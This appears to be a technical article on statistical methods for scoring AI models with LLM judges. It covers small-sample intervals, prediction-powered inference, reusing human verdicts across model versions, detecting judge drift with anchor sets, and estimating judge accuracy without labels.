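| Answers | Ordinary interval, simulated | Ordinary interval, real benchmarks | Wilson's interval, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69% | 85% | 96% |
| 30 | 80% | 91% | 96% |
| 50 | 88% | 93% | 95% |
| 80 | 90% | 94% | 96% |
| 100 | 91% | 95% | 95% |

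On real benchmarks, the ordinary interval was clearly too narrow for samples of up to about 50 answers. In the simulations, which included more extreme pass rates, it was still too narrow at 100. Wilson's interval was reliable at every sample size and takes no extra computation.

Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data many times, is often used for awkward samples, but the standard version did no better than the ordinary formula. Its intervals contained the true value 69% of the time with 15 answers and 91% with 100. If none of the 15 answers is wrong, no resample will contain a wrong answer either.

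The guarantee that PPI++ never does worse than human verdicts alone holds only for large samples. With 15 to 50 human verdicts, it can do worse, because the team must estimate λ from the same few verdicts it uses for the correction. With the example's 100 verdicts, the estimate of λ is 0.54 ± 0.19, and an error of that size hardly changes the result.

### Methods for very few verdicts

One remedy is to estimate λ more stably. The best λ is essentially the slope of a regression line that predicts human verdicts from the judge's, and a slope fitted to a few points can change a lot with a single verdict. In 2025 work that Arawjo draws on, Benjamin Eyre and David Madras found that when human verdicts were very scarce, PPI sometimes did worse than using those verdicts alone. They proposed post-hoc regression, which fits the line with methods that resist extreme slopes.

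The evalstats package also makes its estimate of λ more stable. It draws 800 resamples of the checked answers and finds the share in which the estimated λ is at least 0.5. It then averages the original estimate with that share, giving the original estimate a weight of m/(m + 20), where m is the number of human verdicts. With 20 verdicts the two count equally, and with 100 the original estimate gets 83% of the weight. The package also widens the interval to allow for the uncertainty in λ. When the judge is very good, this caution lowers statistical power, the chance of detecting a real difference, by a few points.

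A Bayesian version of PPI starts from a prior, a statement of which pass rates are plausible before any answers are checked. Suppose people check only 15 answers. They accept 8 of the 12 that the judge passed and none of the 3 that it failed. The hand calculation above would give 0.81 × 8/12 + 0.19 × 0 = 0.54, and its standard error would be calculated as if every answer the judge failed were certain to be wrong, based on only three cases. If every pass rate is equally likely under the prior, the two rates become 9/14 and 1/5. The estimate is then 0.56, with a 95% range of roughly 0.35 to 0.76, which is appropriately wide for 15 verdicts. The drawback is that the prior affects the estimate when there are so few verdicts, so two teams with different priors would report different scores from the same data.

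Evaluators often need many separate estimates, such as the pass rate in each of ten medical specialties, with ten human verdicts per specialty. For each specialty, the method in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) would use verdicts from the other specialties to learn how the judge's scores relate to human verdicts. It would then correct the remaining bias with the specialty's own verdicts, so the estimate stays valid even if that specialty is unusual. In a test on an audit of what language models told people about the 2024 US presidential election, the method substantially narrowed the confidence intervals when labels were scarce.

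The example's team would probably gain little from this method. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation*, in the version presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, proves that the method can beat well-tuned PPI++ only if the relationship between the judge's scores and human verdicts is curved. A pass-or-fail judge gives only two scores, so a straight line always fits the relationship. A judge that rates answers from 1 to 10 could benefit, because people might reject nearly everything below 7 and accept nearly everything above it. In Chen and colleagues' simulations with a three-level judge, PPI++ fell behind more flexible methods as the relationship became more curved.

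### The halving limit

All of these methods can reduce the need for human verdicts only by a limited factor. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that no unbiased method that treats the judge as a black box can have a lower variance than PPI++ with the best weight. The judge can therefore multiply the effective number of human verdicts by at most 1/(1 − ρ²). They also prove that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge agrees with the true verdicts at least half of the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right. Such a judge can at best halve the number of human verdicts needed.

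An example shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose a model gets 9,900 of 10,000 answers right, and the judge also makes 100 mistakes. The judge is most useful if it fails all 100 wrong answers and, by mistake, 100 right ones. Every answer it passes is then right, and the only uncertainty is in the 200 it fails, half of which are right. The variance per answer is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 without the judge and 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005 with it, or about half.

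The proof also implies a tighter limit for less accurate models. If people accept a share b of the answers, the judge can multiply the value of human verdicts by at most 2b. That limit is 1.6 for a model that is right 80% of the time and 1.2 for one that is right 60% of the time.

In practice the savings were usually smaller. On MMLU, Dorner and colleagues found a factor above two only when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, a chatbot test with expert verdicts, the factor stayed below two for all six models that GPT-4 judged. Replacing a judge's yes-or-no verdict with its stated probability raised the factor slightly, but it remained below two for models as good as the judge. The theorem depends only on how the judge compares with the evaluated model, so it applies to a new judge grading a new model as well as to the older judges tested here.

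The limit doesn't apply when a strong model judges a weak one, or when judging is much easier than answering. For example, checking a proof or running a program against tests can be far more reliable than writing the proof or program.

The value of a model's grades for its own answers depends on whether it checks answers better than it produces them. Suppose it grades by answering each question again and comparing, and always gives the same answer. It then passes everything and agrees with people exactly as often as it is right, but because its verdicts never vary, ρ² is zero and the team saves no human verdicts. A separate judge that shares the model's mistakes helps only slightly more. Dorner and colleagues show that on yes-or-no questions, a judge that gets wrong every question the model gets wrong, plus others, can raise the value of human verdicts by at most 12.5%.

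The example assistant is somewhat better at grading than at answering. It agrees with people on 73% of answers but answers only 60% of questions correctly, so the halving limit doesn't strictly apply. Dorner and colleagues extend the proof to such cases by dividing the limit by the ratio of the judge's error rate to the model's, here 27/40. Under the extended limit, no method of this kind could make the team's 100 human verdicts worth more than about 178. PPI++ makes them worth 123.

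This small advantage would disappear if the assistant got better at answering but not at grading. If its grading error rates stayed the same and people accepted more than about 89% of its answers, the share of its verdicts that matched human verdicts would be lower than the share of its answers that people accepted. The halving limit would then apply in full. That limit would also rule out any gain from using the Rogan–Gladen correction on a random sample, because the correction beats human verdicts alone only when ρ² is above 0.5.

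### Which estimator to use

The table assumes that people checked a random sample of the answers being scored and that the judge graded many more. The boundaries for J correspond to a ρ² of about 0.2 and 0.4 when people and the judge each pass around half of the answers. If either pass rate is far from half, the team should calculate ρ² and use it instead of J.

| Human verdicts | J below 0.45 | J from 0.45 to 0.65 | J above 0.65 |
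|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 15 | Collect more before reporting a score | Collect more before reporting a score | Collect more before reporting a score |
| 15 to 29 | Human verdicts alone, Wilson's interval | Human verdicts alone, Wilson's interval | PPI++ with a steadied λ |
| 30 to 99 | Human verdicts alone, Wilson's interval | PPI++ with a steadied λ | PPI++ with a steadied λ |
| 100 or more | Human verdicts alone, or PPI++ for a gain of up to about 25% | PPI++ | PPI++ |

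The table omits Rogan–Gladen because PPI++ is at least as precise in every large-sample case shown. Rogan–Gladen is suited to cases where the human verdicts come from a different set of answers.

The team should choose its row and column before it sees the corrected scores, using a pilot or an earlier test of a similar judge. Even with 100 human verdicts, the estimated range for the example's J is 0.19 to 0.51, which spans two columns. A team that computed every estimate first could pick the score it liked best, and the published margin of error would not account for that choice.

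## Reusing old human verdicts for a new model or a changed judge

Suppose the example's team releases a new version of its assistant and keeps the old version as the judge. The judge can grade 10,000 new answers for a few dollars, but the team's 100 human verdicts are all on the old version's answers. Reusing those verdicts to correct the new score would save a second round of human checking, but it could make the score less accurate than leaving it uncorrected.

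The 60% human pass rate describes only the old version. The judge's sensitivity and specificity might carry over to the new one, since the judge is the same.

### The case for reuse

The Rogan–Gladen correction suits reuse because it takes only the judge's error rates from the old human verdicts. As Lee and colleagues argue, those rates stay the same for a better or worse model if the judge's verdicts depend only on whether an answer is correct. The other estimators also rely on the old pass rate, so they fail when the pass rate changes.

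Suppose people would accept 80% of the new version's answers. The judge then passes 0.60 + 0.35 × 0.80, or 88%, and the old verdicts give these estimates:

| Method | Estimate for the new version (truth: 80%) |
|---|---|
| Old human verdicts alone | 60% |
| PPI | 67% |
| PPI++ | 64% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 80% |

PPI subtracts the 21-point error that the team measured on the old version, but the judge's error on the new version is only 8 points. In a simulation by Lee and colleagues, the true pass rate was 50% and the pass rate in the calibration set ranged from 25% to 75%. Of the five estimators they compared, only Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased across that range.

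PPI++ can be adapted for reuse, but Fiedler proves that this turns it into Rogan–Gladen. Its weight λ has to equal 1/J, which is 2.9 in the example instead of 0.54. Dividing by J reduces precision, so the new version's estimate would be 80% ± 15 points, about as precise as one from 26 fresh human verdicts. If the judge's specificity were 0.90 instead of 0.40, the same 100 old verdicts would give about as much precision as 190 fresh ones. With a weak judge, the team therefore gains little from reuse, even if the judge's error rates never change.

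### When errors depend on which model wrote the answer

In May 2026, Fiedler showed what happens when error rates do change. Evaluators who apply one model's calibration set to another model are using shared calibration. Its error in the new model's score is, in large samples:

[θ × (change in sensitivity) − (1 − θ) × (change in specificity)] / J

Here θ is the new model's true pass rate, J is the judge's value on the old model, and each change is the new value minus the old one.

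Suppose the new version is no better than the old one, but its wrong answers are more persuasive, so the judge's specificity falls from 0.40 to 0.30. The raw score rises from 81% to 85%. The correction divides those 4 points by 0.35, so the team would report an 11-point improvement, from 60% to 71%, when the model hadn't improved.

Fiedler found errors like this when Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B judged answers by Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. The judges saw each model's reasoning but not its final answer, and decided whether the reasoning led to the right answer. The answer key took the place of human verdicts. To imitate a team with an established model and a new one, Fiedler measured the judges' error rates on a third of Qwen's answers and applied them to both models.

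| Subject and judge | True difference (Gemma minus Qwen) | Raw difference | Shared calibration | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | +0.048 | −0.127 | −0.330 | −0.493 to −0.194 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +0.048 | −0.115 | −0.218 | −0.341 to −0.117 |
| Maths, Mistral Large | +0.003 | −0.046 | −0.089 | −0.156 to −0.030 |
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | +0.003 | −0.038 | −0.057 | −0.106 to −0.010 |

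In biology, Gemma was nearly 5 points more accurate than Qwen, but shared calibration put it 33 points behind in one estimate and 22 in the other, and neither interval came near zero. Shared calibration made the error in the raw scores about two or three times as large. In maths, the models were practically tied, but shared calibration again put Gemma clearly behind.

The biology result came mostly from judges rejecting right answers. Mistral Large passed 99% of Qwen's right answers but only 75% of Gemma's. The correction applied the 99% rate to both models, so the rejected answers counted as evidence that Gemma was often wrong. The corrected estimate of Gemma's accuracy was 24%, when the true figure was 77%.

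Fiedler also tried PPI++ with the same total number of human verdicts, split between the two models. In maths the estimated difference was −0.009 with Mistral Large, and the interval (−0.084 to 0.059) contained the true value. In biology the estimate had the right sign but was too large, at +0.149. Dividing a fixed number of verdicts between the models was therefore much safer than using them all on one, although it couldn't make up for a judge that barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

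### The difference in J as a check

Fiedler proposes measuring J separately for each model and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. If the interval excludes zero, the judge is better at grading one model than the other, and the team shouldn't share calibration between them. In biology, the check found differences of −0.29 and −0.35, and both intervals excluded zero.

In maths, the differences were −0.12 (−0.25 to 0.02) with Mistral Large and −0.03 (−0.14 to 0.08) with Gemma 4 31B. Both intervals include zero, so the check detected no problem, yet shared calibration still produced a false difference. Fiedler calls an interval that includes zero necessary but not sufficient for sharing calibration.

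One reason is that the check is imprecise. With 100 human verdicts on each version in the example, the margin on the difference in J would be about 0.23. A fall of 0.10 in specificity, enough to produce the apparent 11-point improvement, would usually go unnoticed. Reducing the margin to 0.05 would take about 2,100 human verdicts per version.

The check can also miss a large change completely, because J depends only on the sum of sensitivity and specificity. Suppose the judge becomes more lenient toward the new version, so that sensitivity rises from 0.95 to 1.00 and specificity falls from 0.40 to 0.35. The two changes cancel in J, which stays at 0.35, but both raise the pass rate. The judge now passes 86% of the answers, and the corrected score is 74% instead of 60%.

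This happened with Fiedler's engineering questions. Mistral Large rejected 80% of Qwen's wrong answers but only 64% of Gemma's, while its sensitivity was slightly higher for Gemma. The interval for the difference in J included zero (−0.25 to 0.04). Shared calibration put Gemma 21 points ahead, but the true gap was 1 point.

Comparing sensitivity and specificity separately is a better check and requires no extra data. It would have flagged Mistral Large in both engineering and maths, where the interval for the difference in one of the two rates excluded zero, but it would have missed Gemma 4 31B in maths.

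Either check requires the team to collect human verdicts on the new model's answers, which it had hoped to avoid. Once it has them, it can estimate the new model's pass rate directly from them. Fiedler suggests that a team could establish stability once, for a particular judge and set of models, and share calibration afterward. That would help most if error rates stayed stable from one version of a model to the next.

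### Successive versions of the same agent

Evidence from coding agents suggests that they often don't. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Jiapeng Li, 2026) examined 35 public configurations of one coding agent, including 20 pairs of older and newer versions. Each configuration had tried to fix the same 250 software issues. GPT-5 mini, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash judged whether each fix worked, and the projects' own tests supplied the reference verdicts.

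All three judges' error rates depended on which agent had written the fix. GPT-6 Sol passed as few as 2% of one agent's failed fixes and as many as 69% of another's. The more capable the agent, the more often its failures passed, even when Li compared failures on the same issue (average rank correlation of 0.82). Eight configurations of a different agent showed the same pattern.

This is a serious problem for reuse, since teams usually release a new version because it is more capable. When Li corrected each new version's score with the judge's error rates on the old version, the average error in the comparison rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

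The raw comparisons were fairly accurate partly because two errors offset each other. An imperfect judge makes the measured difference between versions smaller than the real one, while extra leniency toward the newer version widens it. The correction removes the shrinkage but also divides the extra leniency by J. At the judges' typical error rates, J is about 0.2 to 0.4, so the correction multiplies the error from leniency by about 2.5 to 5.

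The reference verdicts here came from tests, which can be wrong, and Li's human review of the fixes is still pending. But the study also covers 1,106 attempts at web tasks that experts had marked. On those attempts, using one agent's calibration for another raised the average error from 4.3 points to 6.7 and made 58% of the comparisons worse. In Li's simulations, a judge with constant error rates produced no such increase, so sampling noise alone doesn't explain it.

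### Adjusting for what the judge reacts to

If the judge's errors depend on something measurable, such as answer length, a team could correct for it. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating error rates separately for short and long answers, correcting the score within each group, and combining the results. A new version that writes longer answers would then not bias the score, provided length were the only thing that affected the judge's errors. The team in the example has only 40 wrong answers among its 100 verdicts, so it would have to estimate specificity in each group from about 20.

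*Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (2026) develops this idea for teams with a long history of comparisons. Its method uses old human labels to learn how each judge's bias varies with features of a response, then adjusts for those features in the new model's responses. The simulations start from 8,000 historical comparisons by people and judges, far more than the example's team has. The method can't adjust for a feature that nobody measured, and persuasiveness is harder to measure than length.

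Reusing verdicts across tasks has had mixed results. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) tested methods for predicting how people's ratings would be distributed, using seven rating benchmarks. In its preliminary transfer experiments, methods fitted on one benchmark usually beat the raw judge on another but did much worse than methods fitted on the new benchmark's own labels. The paper's own method had an average error score of 0.850 after a transfer and 0.473 without one. Moving from fluency to consistency ratings of the same news summaries barely increased the error, while some transfers from chat data to summaries made the predictions worse.

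### When the judge changes

A changed judge is much easier to handle than a changed assistant. The old human verdicts are still correct because the answers they describe haven't changed. The new judge can grade those 100 answers for less than a dollar at the prices Hisada and colleagues quote, and the team can calculate its sensitivity and specificity by comparing its verdicts with the human ones. The team should discard the old judge's verdicts. This works only if the team saved the full text of the questions and answers.

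Evaluators shouldn't assume that a newer judge is simply stricter and skip this step. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three models score the same machine-learning research proposals.

- **Qwen 3.5 to 3.6:** The newer version was more lenient, by about a third of a standard deviation.
- **Gemma 3 to 4:** The newer version scored weak proposals lower and strong ones higher, so the average changed little.
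- **Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2:** The newer version gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each one, so a team reading only the comments might not have noticed.

No single adjustment suits all of these. Zhang and Yang propose having the new judge score a few dozen items of known quality several times, for about 200 scores in all. If more than half the scores are identical, or good and bad items barely differ, the team shouldn't use the judge. If the ranking has changed by more than the judge's run-to-run variation, the team should rescore everything or keep the old judge. If only the general level of the scores has moved, rescaling them is enough.

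A small test set can give an inaccurate estimate of how much a judge has changed. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the 48 test items but 0.73 stricter on the larger collection. The two versions put 12.5% of the test items on different sides of the acceptance threshold, compared with 33% of the larger collection. Rescaling with the test items reduced disagreement on the larger collection from 33% to 19%.

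### Anchor sets

A team can regrade its old answers after a judge changes only if it knows about the change. Companies sometimes change the model behind a name without announcing it. This is one cause of judge drift, a change over time in how a judge grades. If the average score then falls, the team can't tell whether its assistant got worse or the judge got stricter.

*Who Drifted* (Yitao Li, June 2026) uses an anchor set to detect changes in the judge. The team sets aside some human-labeled answers and has the current judge regrade them at intervals, mixed in with its ordinary work. The anchor answers never change, so a worse assistant can't affect their grades. If those grades shift by more than chance would explain, the judge has changed.

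When a team checks scores every day, it is hard to decide how much movement could be due to chance. An ordinary test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the team runs it once, but a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year if the team runs it on new data every week. Li repeated a standard z-test after every anchor grading, which Li describes as the industry's default practice. The repeated test raised false alarms in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed, and in 67% on a second dataset.

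Li's alternative works like a series of fair bets. Suppose the judge originally passes 81% of the anchors, and the team wants to know if it has become more lenient. (Li's version tracks the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels, but the principle is the same.)

1. Start with a balance of 1.
2. Each time the judge passes an anchor, multiply the balance by 1.095. Each time it fails one, multiply by 0.595.
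3. Raise an alarm if the balance reaches 20.

If the judge still passes 81%, the average multiplier is 0.81 × 1.095 + 0.19 × 0.595, which is exactly 1, so the balance does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, it then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The false alarm rate is therefore at most 5%, no matter how often the team looks or when it stops. If the judge starts passing 90%, the balance grows by about 3% per grading and typically reaches 20 after about 100 gradings.

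The full method adjusts the size of the bets as evidence comes in, and runs separate bets for each scoring criterion and for leniency and strictness. A similar test watches the judge's scores on the assistant's new answers for a fall. A simple rule combines the two alarms:

- If neither test raises an alarm, nothing has detectably changed.
- If the anchor test raises an alarm first, or within a set number of answers after the other test, the cause is the judge.
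- If only the test on new answers raises an alarm, or the anchor alarm comes too late, the cause is the assistant.

When both the judge and the assistant have changed, the verdict is still "judge". The team can't interpret a changed judge's scores on new answers, so it has to measure the judge again before drawing any conclusions about the assistant.

### How well anchors worked

Li tested the method on chatbot answers that people had rated. Each run contained 1,200 answers. After the first 300, the judge changed from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was slightly more lenient.

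| Anchors | How often the judge graded one | Runs in which the method detected the change |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | After every 20 answers | 4 of 60 |
| 150 | After every 8 answers | 37 of 60 |
| 200 | After every 5 answers | 60 of 60 |

The number of anchors and the frequency of grading rose together, so we can't tell from these results which mattered more. Frequency probably did, since the evidence comes from gradings and the smallest setup had only about 45 after the change. Another comparison in the paper puts the largest setup's detection rate at 97%, apparently because two of the 60 alarms came before the judge changed. Detection was also slow, with half of the alarms coming more than about 500 answers after the change.

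The largest setup gave 2 false alarms in 60 runs where nothing changed, a rate with an exact 95% interval of 0.4% to 11.5%. Li had set the limit at 10%, so the result fits the guarantee, but 60 runs are too few to confirm it. A conventional change detector tuned to the same limit had a similar false alarm rate but detected the version change in only 8% of runs.

On a second dataset of rated summaries, with the same settings, the method detected the change in 50 of 60 runs and again gave 2 false alarms.

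The method never attributed this change to the assistant, partly because the judge had become more lenient and the other test detects only falling scores. A stricter judge is a harder case. Li created one by telling Gemini 3.1 Pro to choose the lower score when in doubt. With 200 anchors and a waiting period of 50 answers, the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in 91 of 120 runs. With a waiting period of 300 answers, it did so in 110. On the summaries, it was correct in all 120 runs.

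With too few anchors, an alarm can identify the wrong cause, which can be worse than a slow alarm. When Li artificially lowered the judge's scores by a quarter of the scale, the setup with 50 anchors identified the assistant as the cause in 98 of 120 runs. In 48 of those runs only the judge had changed, so a team that trusted the result would have looked for a nonexistent fault in the assistant.

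These results all come from one author and two datasets, and the runs replayed stored scores instead of querying a live judge. The anchors also pool all topics, so a change in how the judge scores only one topic, such as programming, would be harder to detect.

### What anchors miss

Stable verdicts on an anchor set show that the judge still grades the old answers as it did before. Jiapeng Li points out that they can't show whether the judge is accurate on a new version's answers. In the earlier example, the new version's wrong answers became more persuasive and the corrected score rose from 60% to 71%. The anchors would not have revealed this problem, because the judge itself hadn't changed.

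Anchors can also go out of date. Medical advice that was acceptable last year may be wrong after a guideline changes, and a judge that applies the new guideline would seem to drift from the human labels. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that such corrections fail in production mainly because the judge or the human raters change after the team collects its anchors. People should therefore relabel the anchors from time to time, without seeing the old labels.

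Publishing the anchors is also risky, because a later judge may have been trained on them. In Zhang and Yang's study, the newer Qwen could identify 29% of the research proposals, and the older one only 12%. They found only weak evidence that this affected the scores, but keeping the anchors private has no downside.

### When to reuse, top up or discard

The answer depends on whether the old human verdicts still describe the answers that the team is scoring, by the standard it now uses.

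| What has changed | Old human verdicts | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the team knows of | Reuse | Use them as anchors and keep adding fresh verdicts |
| The judge or its instructions | Reuse | Have the new judge grade the same answers again |
| Some of the assistant's answers, or the mix of questions | Top up | Keep the verdicts that still apply and sample the new material |
| Most of the assistant's answers, as with a new model | Discard for the new score | Collect a fresh random sample |
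| The marking instructions or the subject area | Discard | Start again, including the anchors |

When an assistant that grades itself gets a new version, it belongs in the fourth row because the model and the judge change together. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends recalibrating after any change in subject area, marking scheme, response format or model generation.

Topping up the old verdicts works when a release is small. Suppose new instructions for the assistant leave 7,000 of the 10,000 answers unchanged. About 70 of the 100 old verdicts still hold, and 30 new ones, on answers drawn at random from the 3,000 that changed, bring the sample back to 100. If the team also wants to rescale the judge's scores for the new material, it needs more new verdicts. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), rescaling with fewer than about 40 human-rated items was unreliable.

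Old verdicts that the team discards when scoring a new model are still useful for comparing it with the previous version. If people check the new version's answers to the same 100 questions, each question gives a matched pair of verdicts. Two versions usually succeed and fail on many of the same questions. If the correlation between their verdicts is 0.6, pairing reduces the margin of error on the difference in scores from about 14 points to 9. Reviewers should also recheck some of the old answers, mixed in with the new ones, in case their standard has shifted.

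The judge adds little to a comparison of two versions when both have reference verdicts. Jiapeng Li used reference verdicts for both versions on 80 software issues, and PPI++ narrowed the interval by only 5%.

Even when nothing seems to have changed, a few fresh verdicts protect against changes that anchors can't detect. If the team in the example checks ten random new answers a month and drops its ten oldest verdicts, it will replace the whole set in ten months.

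## Finding unreliable judges when there are no human verdicts

All the corrections so far need human verdicts, and even anchor sets start from answers that people have labeled. With no human verdicts, the example's team could still compare its assistant's grades with those of other judges, or with the assistant's own grades from another run. Such comparisons can prove that a judge makes mistakes, but they can't prove that it is accurate or show how many answers people would accept unless the team assumes something about how judges make mistakes.

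### Why verdicts alone are not enough

The assistant passes 81 of every 100 answers. Very different truths would produce exactly the same verdicts.

| People would accept | Judge's sensitivity | Judge's specificity | Raw score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.95 | 0.40 | 81% |
| 81% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 81% |
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.05 | 81% |

The 40% row is the 60% row with right and wrong answers swapped. The team could rule it out by assuming that the judge does better than chance. That still leaves the example's real situation (60%) and a perfect judge (81%), and the team cannot tell from the verdicts which is true.

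Adding judges doesn't remove the problem. Any labeling of the answers as right or wrong is compatible with any set of verdicts, because changing the labels only changes how accurate each judge is. If ten judges pass the same answer, they may all be right or all be wrong.

### What disagreement proves

Suppose two judges give pass-or-fail verdicts on 100 answers and disagree on 30. On each of those 30, exactly one judge is wrong, so they make at least 30 errors between them. At least one judge must have made 15 or more, and is therefore at most 85% accurate. This holds whatever the correct verdicts are, but it doesn't show which judge is unreliable. Both could be 85% accurate, or one could be perfect and the other 70% accurate.

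Comparing two judges' verdicts doesn't reveal the errors they both make on the same answer. When a second judge graded the example assistant's 10,000 answers, it disagreed with the assistant's own grades on 2,100. This proves only that at least one of them is no more than 89.5% accurate, and it doesn't establish a minimum accuracy for either. In fact, the assistant misgraded 2,700 answers and the second judge misgraded 2,200. Both misgraded the same 1,400, so their disagreements account for fewer than half of their 4,900 errors.

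### An alarm that needs no answer key

In September 2025, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, extended this reasoning to any number of labels. The alarm works as follows:

1. The user sets a requirement, such as every judge being more than 50% accurate on each type of answer.
2. A program goes through every possible make-up of the answer key. For 25 items with three possible labels, there are 351 combinations of totals.
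3. For each one, it checks whether the judges' vote totals would allow all of them to meet the requirement.
4. If none would, the alarm goes off.

Corrada-Emmanuel claims that the alarm has no false positives. If no possible answer key lets every judge meet the requirement, at least one judge must have failed it. That logic is sound as long as each item has a right answer. Corrada-Emmanuel acknowledges that if people would be split on many items, the alarm could go off because of the test and not the judges.

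The demonstration uses 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, in which two graders decided whether answer A won, answer B won, or they tied. One grader was GPT-4 and the other was the combined vote of the dataset's human authors. Both graders failed the 50% requirement when measured against other human experts. One matched the experts on only 1 of 4 comparisons that A had won, and the other on only 1 of 7 ties. Corrada-Emmanuel reports that the vote counts alone were enough to trigger the alarm.

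They are not, because the answer key below fits the same votes and lets both graders pass.

| Grader 1 | Grader 2 | Comparisons | Possible right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 3 | A |
| A | B | 2 | A |
| Tie | A | 1 | A |
| B | B | 10 | B |
| Tie | B | 6 | B for five, tie for one |
| Tie | Tie | 3 | Tie |

With this key, grader 1 is right on 5 of 6 A's, 10 of 15 B's and all 4 ties, and grader 2 on 4 of 6, all 15 and 3 of 4. Both are at least two-thirds accurate on every label, so a correctly calculated alarm set at 50% would stay silent. It would go off only for a requirement above two-thirds. (The paper is also inconsistent about who grader 1 was. Its table captions and vote counts point to GPT-4, while its discussion of the tables points to the human authors.)

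Corrada-Emmanuel's October 2025 follow-up, *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, puts the trigger for the same votes at 46%, which the key above also rules out. The follow-up's item-by-item list also suggests that grader 1 was the human authors. The mistake doesn't affect the principle behind the alarm, but it means the demonstration shows a missed detection, since both graders failed the requirement.

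A more detailed version of the alarm also counts how often each pair of judges gives each combination of verdicts. Suppose two judges each pick A as the winner on 10 items and call the other 10 ties, but disagree on every item. Their totals are identical, so the simple alarm doesn't go off, but the detailed one can detect that they can't both be good.

Neither version can detect a mistake that all the judges make, because they don't disagree about it. The alarms are therefore least sensitive when the problem is most widespread. Corrada-Emmanuel compares them to smoke alarms, which can show that something is wrong but not what caused it.

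### Assuming that judges err independently

To get an actual estimate of accuracy, a team has to assume something about the judges' errors. The best-known method dates from 1979, when Dawid and Skene used it to estimate patients' true responses from several recorded versions. As *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) explains, its key assumption is that once the right label is fixed, each judge's verdict is independent of the others'. The method can start from a majority vote:

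1. Treat the majority verdict on each answer as provisionally correct.
2. Estimate each judge's error rates against those provisional labels.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate how likely each answer is to be right, giving more weight to better judges.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Independence helps because it lets us calculate how often judges should agree at a given accuracy. Suppose half the answers are right, and three judges have the same accuracy, a, on right and wrong answers alike. Two independent judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability a² + (1 − a)². If each pair agrees on 68% of answers, a must be 80% or 20%. The 20% solution is the mirror image again, and the agreement rates can't exclude it. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) picks the solution that better matches the majority vote, which assumes that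 the majority is usually right.

Shared errors make the judges look more accurate than they are, because the method treats all agreement beyond chance as evidence of accuracy. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine models. If three judges were each 70% accurate and their errors were correlated to that degree, each pair would agree on about 74% of answers. The method assumes independent errors, so it would estimate their accuracy at 85%.

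Knowing each judge's true error rate doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose five judges, each 70% accurate, always vote alike and pass an answer, while two independent judges, each 80% accurate, fail it. If right and wrong answers are equally common, treating all seven judges as independent gives an 81% chance that the answer is right. But because the five always agree, their votes carry only as much information as one, and counting them as one gives an 87% chance that the answer is wrong. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) describes more extreme cases, in which assuming independence leads to near-certainty about the wrong label.

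In Kohli's tests on four datasets, Dawid–Skene did about as well as a plain majority vote. It was right on 70.7% of items in one dataset, compared with 72.0% for the majority vote, and it was 0.8 points better in another. In the other two, the methods were within 0.1 points of each other. In Yin and colleagues' test on simulated feedback, elaborate estimators did worse than a simple average for most models.

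Newer methods try to model the shared errors. *CARE* (2026), for example, assumes that the judges' scores reflect both true quality and hidden influences common to several judges, and that the two leave distinguishable patterns. This is more realistic than assuming independence, but the team still can't check it without labels. Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they evaluate diagnostic tests with no reliable reference. Tests that measure the same biomarker tend to fail on the same patients, and *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* notes that ignoring this biases estimates of both the tests' accuracy and how common the disease is.

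### Assuming limits on the judge's error rates

A team can also assume that a judge's error rates lie within certain limits. Suppose the example's team believes that its assistant's sensitivity is between 0.90 and 1.00 and its specificity between 0.30 and 0.60. With a raw score of 81%, the human pass rate must then be between 37% and 82%. That range contains the true 60% but is too wide to be very useful. If the team optimistically put the specificity between 0.60 and 0.80, the range would narrow to 68% to 87%, which excludes the true rate. Collecting more self-verdicts would not reveal the mistake.

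*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, April 2026) builds such limits into a statistical method. The method looks for the pass rate and judge error rates that best fit the data, considering only error rates inside the limits. The limits come from a small set of human verdicts or from outside knowledge, so the method still needs people. On real data with few human verdicts, it cut the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods that set no limits. Setting separate limits for answers on which the judge was more or less confident cut the error by up to about 30%.

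Shen and colleagues also prove that fixing the error rates at wrong values causes a bias that collecting more data does not remove. When the evaluated model gets most answers right, a mistake in the assumed sensitivity causes the most bias.

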